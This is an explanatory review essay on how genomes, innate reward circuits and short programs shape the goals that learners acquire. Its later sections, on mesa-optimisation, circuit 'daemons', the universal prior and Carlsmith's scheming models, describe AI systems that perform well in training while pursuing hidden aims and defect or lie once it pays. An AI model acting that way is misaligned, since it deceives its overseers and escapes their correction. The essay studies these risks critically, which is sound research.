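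The genome also determines which types of neuron exist. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviewed recent atlases that sort mouse brain cells by the genes they express. Neurons were most varied deep in the brain, in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex, where most complex learning happens. They explain this with Byrnes's division of the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and cerebellum, and a "steering subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this account, the learning subsystem gets larger by repeating a few kinds of circuit, while the steering subsystem gets more capable by adding specialised cell types.

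In their view, the steering subsystem acts as the animal's reward function. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of its cells can produce thirst, itching or nausea. But these regions also run reflexes such as swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing, so only part of the variety in their cell types concerns what the animal wants.

Some inherited circuits come close to finished policies. Mice react defensively to a shape that grows rapidly overhead, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine without having met a fox. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In other cases, the animal inherits a structure that experience fills in. The first time young rats explore, they have neurons that form a map of their surroundings, but the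 map's content depends on where the rats are.

Zador argues that innate circuitry accounts for most animal behaviour. A spider hunts from birth, so it is close to a generated policy, while a human child is much closer to a generated learner. Most of the debate about the genome and goals concerns humans.

### Can the genome refer to a learned concept?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the genome cannot directly attach feelings to most human concepts. His argument assumes that the cortex starts out roughly random and learns its concepts from experience. Under that assumption, the genome doesn't determine which neurons come to represent the concept of death. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. So the genome cannot specify a circuit that makes people afraid whenever they think about death. The same reasoning applies to thoughts about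 one's family, gaining power or a partner's infidelity.

Sensory signals, by contrast, arrive at predictable places. A genome could connect a crude detector of cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, and have the detector trigger a reward. Turner concluded that abstract human values must develop from fairly simple innate circuitry and learning. The argument also applies to AI developers. A developer who wants a system to value trees cannot say before training which part of the network will represent a tree.

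A circuit might get around the problem if concepts formed in the same relative positions in everyone, because it could then look for them there. Turner's counterexample was people blind from birth, who care about other people as much as anyone does even though their brain areas take on very different functions. The counterexample is not conclusive, because a circuit might identify a concept by something other than its position.

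One critic suggested that the genome could specify a goal by example. Suppose it contained rough templates of a few trees. Once the brain had developed, an innate process could find the neurons that respond most strongly to all of the templates and connect them to a reward, without needing an exact definition of a tree. Turner accepted that this could work in principle but thought it unlikely to explain much of human motivation, and put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at a few per cent.

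A stronger objection begins with the fact that animals had circuits for regulating hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, including those that these older circuits cause. When a threatening stranger triggers the old fear response, the cortex learns to predict that response from the sight of the stranger. The concept and the fear become connected as the concept forms, so no circuit has to search for the concept afterwards. Turner agreed that the argument should have taken the older circuits into account, but asked for evidence that this mechanism works for abstract concepts.

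Another critic pointed out that "directly specified" has no clear meaning, and proposed a measurable alternative. Let g be a genome, e an environment and f(g, e) the brain they produce together, and let h be some property of that brain, such as how much its owner values status. One can then compare two quantities:

I(g; h) and I(e; h)

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the first quantity is larger, genetic differences predict how people differ in this value better than environmental differences do. This could be true even if no circuit in the brain detects thoughts about status. Turner's argument is about the mechanism, so evidence that a value is heritable does not refute it.

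### Innate circuits that train learned ones

Byrnes proposes several mechanisms in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025). A later essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, compares the knowledge in the cortex to a huge number of unlabelled data entries. Some of these entries must trigger innate reactions, for example when a person learns that somebody finds them attractive. In Byrnes's general solution, a crude innate detector trains a more precise learned one.

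Imprinting in geese is the simplest example. A gosling becomes attached to an object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that this could work as follows:

1. A simple image processor in the brainstem detects something that looks roughly like a mother.
2. During the critical hours, each detection sends a training signal to another circuit, which receives the brain's learned description of the scene. This circuit learns to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at.
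3. After the critical period, the circuit stops learning.
4. Its output travels along an inherited path back to the brainstem, which produces a reward when the gosling is near the object or plans to approach it.

The genome supplies the detector, the timing and the path, while the gosling learns its mother's appearance from experience. The detector cannot be very selective, because goslings separated from their mothers will imprint on boots and boxes. Its cue is a proxy for the mother that nearly always leads to her in nature but can lead to something else in a laboratory.

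Young children often fear strangers, and this fear could also depend on crude cues. In Byrnes's account, signs that an adult is nearby trigger fear unless learned circuits predict that the child is safe. If a stranger stays for a while and plays, the fear fades and the learned circuits start to predict safety, so the child is relaxed the next time this adult appears. The genome does not need to contain information about particular people.

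More abstract social feelings require information about other minds, which Byrnes suggests comes from an overlap between concepts. The activity that represents "his stomach is being punched" partly matches the activity for "my stomach is being punched", so a circuit that has learned to predict a cringe responds weakly to both. The steering subsystem can use this brief echo of another person's feeling as an input. One innate rule might encourage kindness by producing a reward when the echo is pleasant, while another might encourage envy by producing displeasure. If so, a small genetic change could reverse what a person wants for others without changing what they understand about them.

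These are sketches of possible mechanisms. Byrnes says the accounts of imprinting and fear of strangers are practice in thinking about such algorithms and may not describe what brains do.

Readers pointed out that a goal may be hard to keep. If the circuit that recognises the mother stops learning after 16 hours but the rest of the brain keeps changing how it represents what it sees, the meaning of the circuit's inputs will gradually change. Parents also stay attached to a child who looks different every year, so some attachments must be able to follow a changing target. Byrnes considered a rule by which a circuit that detects the mother with 95% confidence updates itself to raise that confidence to 100%. This might let the circuit keep track of her, or it might gradually reinforce a mistake, since no independent signal would correct it.

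Another reader proposed that infants learn in stages, with each stage providing the training signal for the next. An infant would first learn to recognise eyes and voices, then use them to learn what a person is, and later learn about groups and rivals. This could connect an innate drive to a concept as specific as a rival winning a trophy, but an error at an early stage could affect all the later ones.

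### Is evolution a good model of training?

People who worry about AI often cite human evolution as a warning about goal misgeneralisation. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. Quintin Pope, who developed many of these ideas with Turner, argues that evolution is a poor model of how developers train neural networks, because the two searches use different encodings.

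Evolution searches over genomes, which mostly set up reward circuitry and ways of learning. Developers usually search over the weights themselves, which determine behaviour much more directly. Pope therefore rejects the comparison between a trained network in a new environment and a human in the modern world. The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin to the end wall, kept the same weights when the levels changed. Each modern human, by contrast, grew a new brain and trained it in the modern environment rather than the ancestral one, using inherited reward circuitry.

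In Pope's view, the equivalent experiment is a search over reward functions, like the one by Singh and colleagues. If the resulting function rewards only things that usually accompany fitness, new agents trained on it in a different environment will pursue those things even where they no longer improve fitness. Reproductive success itself would make a very poor reward because descendants appear long after the actions that led to them, while rewards for eating and sex come much sooner.

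The environment can then change faster than the inherited rewards. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which migrate according to day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate according to day length. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, add that because animals compete with one another, the behaviour that leads to reproduction also changes as a population evolves, and the reward function has to change in response.

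Pope also points out that a human brain makes billions of learning updates for each evolutionary step, and that evolution cannot correct an individual brain that learns the wrong thing. Developers, however, can inspect a network during training and intervene as often as they like.

The main reply is that the argument about misgeneralisation does not depend on the details of the encoding. Any search that selects for good performance can find many solutions that work in training, most of which fail elsewhere. Unless something biases the search towards the intended solution, we should expect both gradient descent and evolution to find a bad one. One critic added that evolution would probably have produced similar failures if it had selected behaviour directly. Pope strongly disagreed, arguing that selecting behaviour directly would resemble a crude form of gradient descent. Pope expects the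 map from searchable parameters to behaviour to account for most of a search's bias.

Pope's objection weakens the human case as evidence about direct training, but it does not show that direct training is safer, since the CoinRun agents learned a proxy without a genome or an evolved reward. The human case is more useful as evidence about a search that generates reward functions, because it shows that a reward based on cues can persist after those cues stop being reliable in a new environment. Zador instead compares training an artificial network to evolution and learning combined, so "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning" does.

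### Do human values have only a few dimensions?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong essay, makes a more optimistic argument about the genome. It proposes that evolution had to influence behaviour through a few channels, such as the signals from the steering subsystem. The many things that matter to a person would then be compressed into a much shorter list of k numbers before affecting behaviour. This compression would lose some information, which could explain why human values are inconsistent. The bottleneck could also make those values easier for an AI system to learn from observation.

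To estimate how much easier, the essay uses a bound that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng derived for learning by watching an expert. They assume that the expert's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. The learner does not know the weights. It watches m demonstrations, estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates, and finds a policy that accumulates similar amounts. For the learner to do nearly as well as the expert, it is enough that

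m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Discount factor | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (about 10 steps) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
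| 0.99 (about 100 steps) | 120 million | 21 billion |

For the longer horizon, the difference is a factor of 177. The essay concludes that learning values with 1,000 dimensions would be hopeless, while learning values with ten might be feasible.

The bound does not support this conclusion, because it says how many demonstrations are sufficient and not how many are necessary. A different calculation can give a much smaller number. The factor k at the front of the formula comes from requiring the whole list of k estimates to be accurate when their errors are combined as a Euclidean distance. Suppose instead that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, a common assumption that keeps the reward bounded. It is then enough to limit the largest single error, and the requirement becomes

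m ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

With γ = 0.99, this gives 12 million demonstrations for ten features and 21 million for 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in features now less than doubles the number of demonstrations required.

The essay also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε applies to the discounted total reward, which can reach 100 when the reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so the tolerance is 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance would mean ε = 10, which reduces the original figures to about 12,000 and 2.1 million.

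A more basic limitation is that the learner already knows the features. If one of them is "fairness", the formula counts it as a single dimension, however hard fairness is to recognise. The essay's readers disagreed about a similar point. One pointed out that a few directions in a language model's internal activity often control whether it behaves badly in many different ways, which might mean that its idea of goodness is simple. Another replied that a model may also have a single direction for elephants, but a number along that direction would not explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them. The number has meaning only because the rest of the network already represents the concept, so a concept can take up few dimensions and still need a long description.

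The number of dimensions can at least be tested. According to the essay, if people's judgments depend on about ten numbers, a model of a person's values should improve quickly over about the first 150 comparisons between options and only slowly after that. This result would show that a few numbers can predict the judgments, but not that the genome is the reason, since a shared culture could have the same effect.

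### Short rewards and complicated values

*The big picture of alignment talk part 1* uses the size of the genome to argue that the innate generators of human values are simple, perhaps no more complex than tens or hundreds of rough face detectors. A commenter asked how this fits with the view that human values are too complex for any short description. Both can be true if simple generators produce complex values.

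Description length makes this more precise. If a brain's values result from its genome and its experience, then a description of both is enough to reproduce them:

K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + constant

K is the length of the shortest description, and the constant covers the rules of development and learning. A small genome limits only the first term. The second term includes everything a person has seen, heard and read, so it can be enormous. One reader of the bottleneck essay made essentially this point in reply, arguing that we can infer little about the length of a person's values from the length of the reward function that helps to produce them.

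The same reader noted that any effective learning algorithm needs a preference for simple solutions. If human values turned out to be fairly simple, the learning algorithm could explain their simplicity without a small genome.

Language may be the main way that experience adds complexity. *Computational anatomy of human values* (Beren, 2023) proposes that human values are mostly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns mainly by predicting what people say and write, and that simple rewards then connect these concepts to behaviour. Beren describes the proposal as speculative. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* (Byrnes) gives innate rewards a larger role, tracing all human desires, including compassion and a desire for justice, directly or indirectly to an innate reward function. But an indirect link still leaves plenty of room for learning. Two children with the same innate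 desire for approval might come to value different things, such as military honour or religious devotion, if they grow up in different communities.

### Inheriting a reward function

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared passing on a reward function with passing on a policy. They used the same kind of two-level search as Singh and colleagues and measured fitness as the task's own reward, summed over a whole lifetime. Each new agent started with a random policy and learned only from the reward function it inherited.

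Singh and colleagues tested reward functions one by one, whereas Zheng and colleagues used gradient descent, calculating how a small change to the reward function would alter the agent's learning steps and therefore its later score. Their reward function was a recurrent network that took the agent's lifetime history as input, so it could reward different things at different times.

In one task, an agent in a small grid world could collect three objects, whose values were fixed within each lifetime but varied between lifetimes. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward function encouraged each new agent to try A and C, then keep returning to the better one. It always discouraged B. In a version where the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the reward function began to penalise the agent's current habit shortly before each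 swap, which helped the agent adapt faster.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward function with two methods that pass on a policy instead. MAML looks for starting weights that adapt quickly, and RL² trains a recurrent network that uses its memory to adjust its behaviour over a whole lifetime. On the original tasks, RL² did better than the learned reward function. Both RL² and MAML performed well from the start because their agents could already move around, while agents that inherited only a reward function had to learn this first. Those agents eventually did about as well as the ones using RL², and better than the ones using MAML.

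The order changed when the experimenters swapped the agent's left and right controls, and its up and down controls. New agents trained with the learned reward function still learned the task, but the inherited policies did poorly because they encoded which control to use as well as where to go. The reward function also worked for agents with four additional diagonal moves, and for agents that used Q-learning, a different learning algorithm from the one in the outer search. The inherited policies could not be used in either case.

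Zheng and colleagues describe the difference as one between knowing "what" to do and knowing "how" to do it. The reward function carried over to new controls because it responded to changes in the agent's situation rather than to the actions that caused them. A reward function that depended on particular actions might have failed as the policies did. They stress that they did not set out to show that rewards are the best place to store knowledge. The best place probably depends on the task.

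The new conditions changed how an agent could reach the objects but not which objects were worth reaching. B was never worth more than zero in training, so the learned reward function taught agents to avoid it. If B became the most valuable object, new agents would probably still learn to avoid it competently, whatever their controls. The property that preserves a good goal when the body or learning algorithm changes would also preserve a bad one. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. They did not test compression either, since gradient descent adjusted the reward network's weights directly and they did not compare the network's size with that of the policies.

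These results favour generating the reward function over generating the policy when a designer wants a goal to survive changes to an agent's body or learning algorithm. The drawback is a slow and possibly dangerous start, which may be why animals also inherit reflexes for threats that leave no time to learn. But a compact generator for the reward function makes only the training signal compact. The agent's goals can still depend on cues that stop being reliable, as when a gosling hatches next to a boot and imprints on it.

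## What do searches over short programs favour?

A short program can describe behaviour that would otherwise take thousands of weights, and people can usually read it. Program synthesis searches for such programs automatically. Most of the programs below choose an agent's actions directly instead of producing a network's weights, so they are not strictly generative encodings. They are still useful evidence because their length and language are explicit.

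### Primitives as a prior

A program search needs a language made up of primitives, such as sensor readings and actions, and grammar rules for combining them. *DiPRL* (2026) describes one common method, which starts with a random program and repeatedly modifies it using these rules.

Karel, for example, is a small language for moving a robot around a grid and handling markers. Suppose the robot is in a corridor, and in training the marker is always in the last cell before the end wall. Both of these programs reach it:

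while noMarkersPresent: move

while frontIsClear: move

If the marker moves to the middle of the corridor, the first program stops there and the second continues to the wall, as the CoinRun agents did. Suppose the search draws programs at random, choosing with equal probability among six kinds of statement, five sensor tests and five actions. Each program then has a probability of 1/(6 × 5 × 6 × 5) = 1/900, or about 9.8 bits, so this language favours neither goal. If the robot could recognise a marker only by combining a colour test with a shape test, the first program would be at least five times less likely than the second. If the robot could not sense markers at all, the search could find only the second. The designer's choice of sensors therefore sets part of the prior over goals.

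The choice also determines whether the search is feasible. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) combines small programs with logical rules and a strong preference for simple policies. Its method uses one to five demonstrations to learn tasks such as chasing a target or fencing it in. According to the paper, even moderately sophisticated programs can require an impractically large search.

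### Repeating a manoeuvre

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) looked for programs that could repeat a behaviour more often than training required. In one task, a car had to leave a space between two parked cars, which is easy if the space is wide but takes several moves forwards and backwards if it is tight.

Their programs were state machines. A state machine has a few modes, each with a simple action, and conditions for switching between them. The search found this program for the car:

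1. Drive forwards and to the left until the car in front is close.
2. Reverse to the right until the car behind is close, then return to step 1.
3. Once there is room to leave, drive forwards and to the right until the car is parallel to the lane.

The program has only ten learned numbers: four thresholds, and a speed and steering angle for each mode. It doesn't fix the number of repetitions, so the car goes back and forth more times in a tighter space.

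Such programs are hard to find by gradient descent because the switches between modes are abrupt. Inala and colleagues therefore alternated between two steps. The "teacher" step found a sequence of actions for each starting position that earned a high reward and resembled what the current program would do. The "student" step then fitted a state machine to those sequences. When they optimised state machines in the same language directly, the results were poor even in training.

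They compared this method with neural networks on six control tasks, training each method five times and keeping the run that did best in training. No state machine needed more than four modes. The state machines succeeded in every test on four of the tasks. In the other two, the quadcopter sometimes collided near the end of a longer obstacle course. The networks mostly did well in training but poorly in the new conditions, except on the pendulum and swimming tasks. Training on a wider range of parking spaces helped the network up to a point, but then its performance in training began to fall.

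The teacher had a model of how the car moves, while the networks learned by trial and error. Inala and colleagues respond that the networks were already almost perfect on most training tasks, so the teacher's model does not obviously explain their failures in the tests.

### Programs or experimental set-up?

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) repeated this parking experiment and two others that had favoured programs, and found that the set-up explained much of the programs' advantage.

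One of the others used a racing simulator. In 2018, Verma and colleagues had found that programs built from simple controllers could complete unfamiliar tracks on which neural networks crashed. The networks were faster on the training tracks, so Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs generalised better because they drove slowly. The reward at each moment was

V · (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

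where V is the car's forward speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. Extra speed increases the reward only if the expression in brackets is positive. The original experiment used β = 1, so a car on the centre line gained from speed at any angle below 45°. With β = 0.5, the limit is about 27°, which encourages more caution.

With the lower β, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track. Ten of these also completed one unfamiliar track and nine completed another, whereas every network trained with the original reward had crashed on those tracks. On a harder training track, only four of 15 networks learned to finish a lap, but all four also completed both of its test tracks. The average lap on the easier training track took 77 seconds with the lower β, 54 with the original reward and 61 for the program. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture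 that the programs would also crash on new tracks if the search had optimised them better for the training tracks. If so, the programs drove cautiously because the search was weak, not because of the language they were written in.

The second experiment used Karel. The programs could sense only neighbouring cells, while one of the networks in the original comparison saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network with the programs' local sensors and a record of its last action. The last action matters because a robot on a staircase can receive the same readings going up and coming down. The table shows average returns on the small training grids and then on grids of 100 by 100 cells:

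| Task | Programs | Network, whole grid | Network, local sensors and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Top up markers | 0.81, then 0.21 | 0.32, then 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45, then 0.45 | 0.29, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.45, then 0.00 | 0.90, then 0.00 | 0.59, then 0.04 |

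The choice of sensors mattered a great deal, but the right sensors could help a network as much as a program. If the robot sees only nearby cells, it can learn a strategy such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can learn to depend on details of the small grids it was trained on.

Parking remained difficult for both. State machines solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of the tighter test cases, while networks solved 86% and 18%. The state machines' success rate fell less from training to test, but the networks still solved slightly more test cases. However, two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. The percentages are averages over every run, whereas Inala and colleagues kept the best of five runs, which may partly explain why state machines looked so much better in their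 paper.

In a later version of the work, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour and colleagues propose that generalisation requires a representation that can express a policy that generalises and a search that can find it. They conclude that the languages in these benchmarks could express much the same policies as the networks, and that changing the inputs and rewards helped gradient descent find the ones that generalise. *EliteTable* (2026) describes a newer system that improves control programs by revising their source code. It also leaves the comparison open, acknowledging that it has no matched test against neural training.

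These experiments measured success at the task. A car that hits its neighbour in a tight space has failed to park, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a different goal.

### Curiosity programs from one gridworld

A program can also produce the reward an agent learns from, as in the searches over reward functions by Singh and colleagues. In *Meta-learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that reward an agent for exploring. Their primitives included neural networks, memory buffers and operations for comparing predictions. The networks inside a program started with random weights and learned during the agent's lifetime, so agents inherited the program but not the trained weights.

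The search allowed at most seven operations per program, which left about 52,000 programs after duplicates and programs that could not work were removed. Each program rewarded an agent in a simple gridworld and was scored by the number of different cells the agent visited. Testing every program would have been slow, so a model predicted which were promising from their operations. The search tried 26,000 programs in 13 GPU-days. Only about 0.5% of the program space was clearly better than the rest.

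The best program had five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows it, then gives the network the states before and after a step. The reward is large if the two predictions differ. Since the network learns to imitate the agent's policy, the agent earns reward for moving between states in which it tends to act differently. Thirteen of the 16 best programs were variants of this one. Alet and colleagues suggest that people had overlooked it because it seemed too simple to work.

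They then tested the 2,000 programs selected in the gridworld on two new tasks, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a two-part pendulum. More than 90% of the programs that had been clearly good in the gridworld also did well on each new task. They tested the 16 best on two simulated robots, an "ant" and a one-legged hopper. On the ant, the range within one standard deviation of the average score was 67.5 to 80.0 for these programs, 67.4 to 98.8 for algorithms designed by people, and −95.3 to −39.9 for simple baselines such as a constant reward. The programs could work on such different tasks because their language automatically uses a convolutional network for images and an ordinary one for lists of numbers.

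On these tasks, a second program combined the curiosity reward i with the task's own reward r:

((1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r) / (1 + i)

Here t is the agent's age and T is its lifetime. At the start the agent receives only i. If i is 0.1 and r is 1, the combined reward rises to about 0.51 halfway through its lifetime and 0.92 at the end. Alet and colleagues found this formula using the spacecraft task, so the task was not entirely new to the system.

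The curiosity reward, a proxy for visiting new cells, stayed useful in very different environments, so a proxy learned in one simple world can generalise well. But the experiment doesn't show that brevity was the reason, because Alet and colleagues didn't run the same search with longer programs or with a neural network as the reward function. The adaptable primitives could explain much of the transfer. Exploration is also useful in almost any environment, while most goals are more specific.

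### Could brevity produce an objective?

The programs for driving and parking contain conditions and actions but no explicit objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that pressure for short descriptions could favour policies that do contain one. Under its definition, a system is an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, so behaviour that appears goal-directed is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for ways to do so. The paper calls an optimiser produced by training a mesa-optimiser.

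The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a complex environment, a policy that lists the right response to every situation has a long description.
2. A search procedure and an objective can produce the same behaviour from a much shorter description, because the search works out each response when the agent needs it.
3. Training favours policies with short descriptions.
4. Therefore, training tends to produce a policy that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own.

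If many objectives fit the training data and the shortest is usually a proxy, then the policy's objective will probably not be the intended one.

The paper illustrates this with a single long maze. Suppose the route has 1,000 junctions with two options each, so a list of turns takes 1,000 bits. If a program that can search any maze takes 400 bits, a preference for short programs favours the general solver, even though training included only one maze. But that solver could still have the wrong objective. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, gave a similar example in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, so a solver that looks for the arrow does as well as one that looks for the exit until someone moves the arrow.

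The paper connects this argument to the choice of encoding by noting that evolution has to specify the brain through DNA. This "information funnel" adds pressure to compress the brain's structure, which might favour brains that search. If so, a generative encoding could affect whether a learner has an internal objective at all, as well as which one it has.

A simple model in the paper shows when search is worth its cost. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies. Training supplies P bits, which it has to divide among N situations that need different behaviour. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of them, so each situation receives

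(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 bits, and a search procedure uses 1,000 of them and contributes 20 bits in each situation. With ten situations, each gets 1,000 bits without search and 920 with it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and 29 with it. Search becomes worthwhile once there are more than 50 situations. The model assumes that situations have nothing in common, so it excludes simple rules that cover many of them.

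### Short or fast?

A short program can take a long time to run. If an agent has three options at each of its next ten moves, a planner that checks every sequence has to check 59,049. A table of responses might be enormous, but using it takes only one lookup. Penalising description length therefore favours search over precomputed responses, and penalising running time does the opposite. Hubinger agreed in the interview that a preference for shallow networks would work against search, because a search needs many successive steps.

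Generative encodings resemble the first kind of penalty, because a small CPPN or hypernetwork limits the description of the weights but can still produce a very large, deep network. If the compression argument is correct, it should apply especially strongly to these generators.

Penalising running time might make internal objectives less likely, but make any that do arise more likely to be proxies. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a system saves time if training has already found which proxies are useful. For example, a child who cared only about spreading genes would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having descendants decades later, which takes much longer than disliking pain.

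Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *Open question* (2018) whether a penalty that covers computation would rule out unwanted agents completely. Specifically, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", an agent that performs well for reasons of its own and might stop when the circumstances change. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Every step of a calculation needs its own gates, so the circuit's size reflects the amount of computation as well as the length of the description. *Risks from Learned Optimization* conjectures, speculatively, that the smallest circuit could not contain a daemon. An agent that first works out why it should perform well does more computation than a circuit that simply performs well, so removing that reasoning should make the circuit smaller.

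One reply gives a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person would say after thinking for n steps, where n can be anything up to 100. The straightforward circuit simulates 100 steps and uses a selector to read the answer at step n. A circuit that always reads the answer at step 100 needs no selector, so it uses fewer gates. It is still right throughout training if the simulated person decides to keep the answer from step n unchanged on every input that could come from training. On other inputs, the person could use the extra steps to change the answer. The smallest circuit would then contain an agent with its own aims. This undermines the conjecture as a universal claim, but the task in the example already requires simulating a person. The example is weak evidence about tasks such as parking, where a good solution doesn't have to simulate one.

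A related argument concerns the universal prior of Solomonoff induction, which weights a program of length L by 2⁻ᴸ, however long it runs. A very short program could simulate a universe that has simple physical laws and eventually produces intelligent beings. These beings might realise that someone is using their output as a prediction, and predict accurately until they could gain something by lying. Suppose this program is 250 bits long, including instructions for where in the universe to read the output, and an ordinary predictor is 300 bits long. The program that simulates the universe then has 2⁵⁰ times as much weight, although nobody intended to create an agent.

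The main objection is that such a program would need an absurd amount of computation. No practical search comes close to running one. If the prior also added the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, a simulation of 10⁶⁰ steps would add about 199 bits and a predictor that runs for a billion steps about 30. The totals would be 449 and 330 bits, so the prior would favour the ordinary predictor. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) mentions the argument about simulated agents in a footnote and doubts that theoretical arguments that assume unbounded computation deserve much weight.

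### Is search shorter than a good set of rules?

The maze argument compares a search procedure with a list of turns, but a policy can also be a short rule. "Keep your right hand on the wall" solves many mazes, and in a language like Karel it might take only 60 bits. Selecting for brevity would favour it over both the list and the search procedure. The rule has a stopping condition, but it does not compare plans or represent an objective. Similarly, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a class of gridworlds has optimal programs whose size grows only polynomially with the number of regions in the grid, so a policy that finds the shortest path need not list a move for every cell.

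The length of a search procedure also depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in planning command, calling it with an objective might take 30 bits. Without one, the program has to include a planner built from simpler operations. When the interviewer asked in which languages optimisers are simple, including the "language" of neural network weights, Hubinger answered, "I don't know." Hubinger guessed that implementing a basic search in a neural network is not very hard, and that most systems trained at the time had no such structure and relied on collections of heuristics.

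The search also has to be able to reach the short solution. *Risks from Learned Optimization* notes that methods such as gradient descent need a path of gradual improvements, and that half of a search algorithm may be useless. The experiments with programs had similar difficulties. Direct optimisation of state machines failed even though good ones existed, and Alet and colleagues found that adding or removing one operation could drastically change a program's behaviour.

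Rajabpour and colleagues report one case where a program search did find an internal search procedure. They designed a maze with so few walls that following a wall doesn't work, and an agent needs to remember which cells it has visited. They used FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an evolutionary process builds on the successful ones. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, which checks all the cells one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on until it finds the goal. The program was perfect on both the 20 by 20 training mazes and larger 100 by 100 mazes, while a neural network with memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

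This program is arguably an optimiser under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, since it searches through paths for one that passes an explicit test. The result fits the idea that search becomes valuable when simple rules fail, but it is weak evidence about brevity, because FunSearch selected programs for their reward and not their length, and the experimenters ran it only once. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm that probably appeared many times in the language model's training data, so that data served as the prior. (*EliteTable* raises the same concern about its own well-known tasks.) The algorithm also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. The experiment had no green arrow or similar proxy, so it could not show whether the program would have the wrong objective.

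### How much does a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines the last step, from a preference for short descriptions to a particular goal. It is about models that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. Many goals could motivate this, so a search biased towards simplicity could select the simplest of them, whereas a model that behaves well because it shares the intended goal has to represent that particular goal.

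The size of this advantage depends on what "simple" means. One measure is the length of the model's algorithm when written as code, but that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm, because parameters are limited and a simpler algorithm leaves more of them for other purposes.

By this measure, the saving appears tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. Replacing honesty with the simplest imaginable goal would then save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. Even this overstates the saving, because the model has to represent honesty anyway to predict and influence people. The goals differ only in how many bits it takes to point to the relevant concept. If all 10,000 concepts are equally easy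 to point to, that takes about 13 bits for any of them.

A small reduction in a goal's complexity could still matter if training followed something like the universal prior, under which ten extra bits make a goal about 1,000 times less likely, however large the rest of the model is. Carlsmith's estimate fits better with the view that simplicity helps by freeing parameters, in which case other disadvantages could easily outweigh it. Carlsmith points out that a scheming model has to do extra reasoning, for instance to decide that performing well in training serves its aims, and guesses that this outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Carlsmith also notes that a preference for simplicity may help a model describe the world because real patterns tend to be simple, but that there is no similar reason for its goals to be simple.

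Encodings could change this calculation. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the network already contains the concepts, so a goal only has to point to one of them. A small generator that specifies a goal before learning begins has no learned concepts to point to. *Risks from Learned Optimization* makes this point about evolution. Early humans could not infer the existence of DNA from what they saw, so a desire to spread one's genes would have required an innate model of DNA, while food and pain relate directly to the senses. The difference in length between a proxy and the intended goal could therefore be much larger in a genome than in a network that training adjusts after it has learned about the world.

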